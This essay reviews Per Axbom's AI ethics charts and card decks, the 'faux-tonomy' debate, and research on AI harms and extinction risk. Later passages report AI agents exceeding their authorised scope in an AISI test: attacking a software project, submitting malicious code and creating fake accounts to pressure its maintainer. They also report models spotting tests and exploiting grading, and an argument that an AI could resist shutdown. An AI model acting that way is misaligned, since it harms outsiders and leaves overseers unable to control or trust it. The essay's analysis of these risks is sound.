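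Participants were also unsure whether to discuss one tool, all of their work or the whole industry, so the researchers added a line where the group could write down its topic. This confusion is a point in favour of Axbom's second exercise, which starts from a particular service. Groups doing the first exercise could name a product before they begin.

A participant with autism and ADHD skipped a card because it had two questions on it, and recommended one question per card. Every card in Axbom's deck has at least two questions. This is one person's preference, but one question per card would be easy to try.

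The finding about equal participation is less likely to apply to the chart. In the online workshops, equal participation depended on software that assigned turns, and in the Moral-IT workshops people divided up a pack of cards. The chart is a single image, so a confident manager can easily dominate the discussion. Both decks also had questions from the start, so the results are more relevant to Axbom's 2026 cards than to the original chart.

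Both studies are limited because the researchers tested tools they had made themselves and used no comparison groups. A willing team with a free hour might have had an equally good conversation without the cards.

Neither study measured whether a product became safer, and there are good reasons to doubt that better discussion makes products safer. Elsayed-Ali and colleagues point out that a team may lack the power to act on what it finds. In the Moral-IT study, industry participants worried that a less scrupulous competitor could undercut a company that spent money on ethics. A useful test of Axbom's chart would have some teams use it while others discussed their products for the same length of time without it. Six months later, researchers would compare what each team had changed.

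## How did the 2021 chart shape Axbom's chart of AI harms?

Axbom announced "The Elements of AI Ethics" on 2 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that it "borrows from and builds on" the 2021 chart. It has 18 elements in the same six sections, plus a tile for a harm he considers imaginary. One of its main concerns, makers who blame their machines, had already led him to correct the older chart's web page in 2022.

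### The word "autonomously"

The correction was to the entry on invisible decision-making, where Axbom had written that people understand algorithms less "the more autonomously they are allowed to progress". A critic called @Shamar told Axbom on Mastodon that this was science fiction presented as research. In @Shamar's view, companies program some software statistically, by feeding it data, and then pretend that it has a will of its own so that nobody has to answer for what it does. @Shamar argued that the software's output is determined by its input and the state of the machine, and that companies shouldn't use it if working out what it will do is too expensive.

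Axbom quickly gave up the word "autonomously" but was more reluctant to drop "progress". He asked @Shamar to imagine a bot that adapts to its conversations on Mastodon. Its creator dies, nobody else can access the code, and five years later the bot converses much better. Axbom suggested that it had progressed. @Shamar replied that the programmer had only spread the programming over time, and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages after learning from Twitter users. Tay's programmers chose Twitter as the source and decided how to process the tweets, even though they didn't pick each one.

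Axbom then rewrote the sentence to attribute the loss of understanding to human causes, such as faulty documentation and the growing number of people involved. In a post about what he called "faux-tonomy", he argued that describing software as autonomous supports the illusion that machines think and gives their makers an excuse. He added that software can't learn what nobody programmed it to learn, or decide that it no longer wants to do something.

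The correction wasn't thorough. The entry on psycho-engineering still describes authority shifting "from human to machine", and in 2023 Axbom wrote that AI "can be seen as avoiding regulations".

In the 2023 chart, the excuse has its own element, accountability projection. Axbom compares it to a manufacturer claiming that a washing machine has a mind of its own when it shrinks your clothes. He says it is very similar to "moral outsourcing", a term coined by the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury. Axbom had already called machines "perfect scapegoats" in the 2021 entry on unaccountability, before the argument with @Shamar. The argument may have sharpened his view, but nothing shows that it led to the new element. The rewritten sentence, however, went into the 2023 chart word for word.

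Some of the faux-tonomy post is now outdated. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, can finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, with nobody directing them while they work. Language models also learn abilities that their developers didn't specify. Axbom could say that "programmed" covers everything that results from training, but then his claim about learning would be compatible with anything a model learned.

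His point about responsibility still holds, because it doesn't depend on denying autonomy. A dog acts on its own, and its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone. A company that chooses to release an agent, knowing that nobody can fully predict its behaviour, arguably has more to answer for than the maker of a washing machine. Denying autonomy could also make a team less careful, because people who think their software can only follow instructions have less reason to watch it.

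The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to deal with such behaviour in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a cybersecurity test. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, so people clearly share the responsibility, but nobody had told the agents to do this. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI concluded that harm can come from agents exceeding their authorised scope as well as from people misusing models. The 2023 chart has no element for agents exceeding their authorised scope.

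### What carried over

Axbom mostly doesn't say which older element each new one comes from. The matches in the table are based on his descriptions, and another reader could reasonably match some elements differently.

| Section in 2023 | Element in 2023 | Closest element in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Accountability projection | Unaccountability |
| | Monoculture | Monoculture |
| | Power concentration | Power concentration |
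| | Deception by design | None |
| | Fearmongering sentience claims | None |
| Machine | Acceleration of bias and prejudice | Algorithmic injustice |
| | Invisible decision-making | Invisible decision-making |
| Society | Values detachment | None |
| | Acceleration of misinformation | None |
| Human | Acceleration of fraud and deepfakes | None |
| | Acceleration of injustice | Algorithmic injustice |
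| | Content moderator trauma | Worker endangerment (in Environment) |
| | Data / privacy breaches | Privacy devaluation, with some naive recklessness |
| | Instigation of self-harm and violence | None |
| Supervision | Obscured data theft | None |
| | Regulatory avoidance | Regulation defects and geographic resistance |
| Environment | Supply chain neglect | Supply chain neglect |
| | Carbon costs | Ecological neglect |

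Four elements keep their 2021 names and most of their text, seven are new versions of older ones, and seven have no direct predecessor. Under monoculture, for example, Axbom repeats the 2021 description and adds figures about the text that AI companies train on. One of these is that more than 80% of Wikipedia articles come from Europe and North America.

The new versions are mostly narrower. Worker endangerment covered moderators and staff who suffer from knowing that their work harms others, while content moderator trauma covers only the moderators. The newer element is also under Human instead of Environment, though the older one would have fitted under Human just as well. Privacy devaluation was mostly about users' attitudes, while the 2023 element is more about how personal data gets into AI tools: companies collect it from the web, users type it in, and the tools link details from many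 sources.

Four of the names begin with "Acceleration". Axbom sees AI as speeding up harms that people already cause, which fits his view of who is responsible for them.

Most of the seven additions reflect the arrival of generative AI. Under deception by design, Axbom criticises companies that make chatbots seem to think or feel remorse, and points out how little we know about the long-term effects on users. Under fraud and deepfakes, he links to the story of Jennifer DeStefano, who got a call that sounded like her 15-year-old daughter being kidnapped. The girl was safe, and DeStefano believed that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice.

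Later evidence supports these choices. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports a steady rise in incidents such as deepfake scams and delusions brought on by chatbots.

"Obscured data theft" is more contentious, because courts were still considering in 2023 whether the practice was legal. Axbom mentions the defence that AI companies use images to adjust a model and don't store copies of them, but he still calls the practice theft. Values detachment is the most speculative of the seven. Axbom worries that people who let a machine decide will stop doing the reasoning, which may have mattered more than the decision. The idea draws partly on permanent impact, the 2021 element about values that people build into software.

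About 20 of the 32 older elements have no counterpart in the 2023 chart, including exclusion, abuse enablement and the attention economy. Biometric abuse is a surprising omission, since face recognition depends on AI. So is lack of ethical ownership, which an employer could fix by making someone responsible for ethics. Axbom writes that the older harms are "all still relevant" and that the new chart is a more focused overview, but a team that uses only the AI chart won't see the ones it omits. Neither chart has an element for people who lose their jobs to automation.

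### "It will kill us all!"

The 2023 chart has a tile labelled "It will kill us all!", which resembles nothing on the 2021 chart. Axbom marks it as an "Imagined Harm" that "bad actors want regulators, media and YOU to focus on", and he labels the 18 elements "Real harm that is actually happening". The 2023 chart came out three days after AI researchers and company heads signed a statement calling on the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

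Axbom's reasons are that there is no evidence for the danger, that talk of it draws attention away from present harms, and that such talk helps the people who spread it. He thinks the talk makes AI seem all-powerful, which leads people to trust its output and to blame the machine when something goes wrong. He also thinks it lets the industry's biggest names present themselves as the only ones who can save us, and so tell lawmakers how to regulate.

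The tile overstates the view it criticizes, which makes that view easier to dismiss. The signatories wrote about a risk, and someone can take a risk seriously without believing that AI *will* kill everyone. Axbom also connects the danger with claims that AI is sentient, but the main arguments for it don't need sentience. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two routes to extinction. Someone could use AI to make a weapon, or an AI system could pursue goals that conflict with ours and resist being shut down, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. As evidence for the weapons route, they cite researchers who showed in 2022 that a system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Axbom should find that danger easier to accept, because it comes from people.

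*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by AISI in October 2026, provides some evidence about the other route as well. It examines why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

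This supports one step in the argument, that a capable agent may knowingly harm outsiders while pursuing a task, but it is far from human extinction. AISI reported no resulting harm and had run the test without the usual safeguards. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often, so their behaviour outside a test may not have improved as much.

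Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. His warning is an expert's judgement supported by a plausible mechanism, not a measurement, and an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who know little about AI, or want to sell it, take the danger seriously.

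Axbom's claim of "no evidence" was too strong in 2023 and is harder to defend now. He also writes that many of the harms on his chart "were predicted before they happened", and by the tile's standard those predictions would once have been imaginary too. Nobody can have direct evidence of extinction in advance. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 reply to critics who dismiss the risk, argues for caring about both short-term and long-term dangers. It treats this as ordinary risk management, in which people routinely prepare for disasters that have never happened to them.

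### Does it distract people?

The claim about distraction is easier to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes, for example by how likely they were and how much they would matter.

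The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely in any case. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would suggest distraction, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such effect.

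Axbom's caption names three audiences: regulators, media and "YOU". The experiments are good evidence about "YOU", at least shortly after people read a few headlines. They don't show how newspapers use their space or legislators use their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding and regulatory attention.

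Swoboda and colleagues give two examples of how regulators acted. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but not whether they would have done more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

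### Does it help AI companies?

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies gain much from the story, because industries such as tobacco have usually played down their risks and frightening the public invites regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company can talk about a distant danger to humanity while keeping quiet about a specific fault in its own product.

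Companies may well benefit, but that doesn't tell us whether the danger is real. The term "bad actors" is also unfair to people who gave something up to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI, left Google in 2023 partly so that he could criticise the company freely.

A better version of the complaint doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* argues that predictions of doom and of utopia both treat technology as an unstoppable force and everyone else as passive witnesses. This argument keeps Axbom's insistence that people are making these decisions and could make different ones, which seems the most valuable part of his criticism.

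He takes that insistence too far when he writes in his announcement that the harms are "human-made and hence are under human control". People make many things that they can't control afterwards. Axbom knew this in 2021, when he included viral reproduction and permanent impact, but neither element is on the 2023 chart.

### The hammer and the cards

Makers can also avoid blame by claiming that AI is too simple to raise special questions. Axbom (2023) published *If a Hammer Was Like AI* in June 2023 to answer people who say that AI is "just a tool", no different from a hammer. His poster shows a hammer that copies other people's buildings without consent and mostly hits the thumbs of "Black, Brown and underserved people". If it breaks and hurts someone, the manufacturer claims that it has a mind of its own. The poster's nine labels cover 11 of the chart's 18 elements, but not the extinction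 tile.

In *If a hammer was like AI*, the page that explains the poster, Axbom accepts that AI is a tool and objects only to calling it "just" a tool, which he thinks people do to avoid accountability. This is consistent with accountability projection, because a company can call its product a mere tool when selling it and claim it has a mind of its own when it fails.

Axbom is less careful with numbers in the poster. He puts the hammer's energy use at about 100 times that of other tools, a figure he admits is "intentionally provocative". One way he reaches it is by taking an estimate that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search and assuming that people need ten queries to get what they want. The page also gives three million AI engineers as 0.0004% of the world's population. The correct figure, which he uses on the chart's page, is about 0.04%.

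Axbom now offers two card decks about AI. "Elements of AI Ethics" has 18 cards in the familiar six categories, so it probably has no card for the imagined harm. "Harms of the AI ecosystem" also has 18 cards and is based on a separate infographic. Its four categories cover building AI, who controls it, what happens when organisations use it on people, and what it leaves behind. This deck moves furthest from the 2021 chart because it drops the six sections.

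### How researchers sort the same harms

Axbom chose his elements alone, whereas Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) worked with over 25 volunteers on *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They started from more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC collection, surveyed people who used the collection, reviewed earlier schemes and consulted experts. Between February and April 2024, volunteers applied draft categories to 39 incidents, producing more than 1,000 labels. The group measured how often the volunteers agreed and rewrote definitions that caused confusion.

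Abercrombie and colleagues' scheme has nine types of harm and 69 more specific harms. It took hundreds of hours to develop, and nobody outside the group had tested it when the paper was written. They discuss more than a dozen earlier schemes but don't mention Axbom's charts.

Like Axbom, they concentrate on near-term and documented harms, but they do so by limiting their subject, without calling other dangers imaginary. They label each harm in an incident "actual" if the sources state that it happened and "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. On Axbom's chart, a harm is either happening or imagined, which leaves no place for one that is likely but hasn't happened yet. Slattery and colleagues go further and list the safety of AI systems themselves alongside misinformation and privacy.

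Other researchers sort harms by how they come about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates intentional harm, such as misuse, from unintentional harm, such as AI failures and failures of human oversight. The AISI incident would fit under both AI failures and failures of human oversight.

Axbom's looser method lets him include things these schemes would miss. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately classify harms and leave out their causes, so they have no category for a company that blames its own software, which Axbom calls accountability projection. Makers do this after the damage, and it makes the next case more likely because nobody has had to fix anything.
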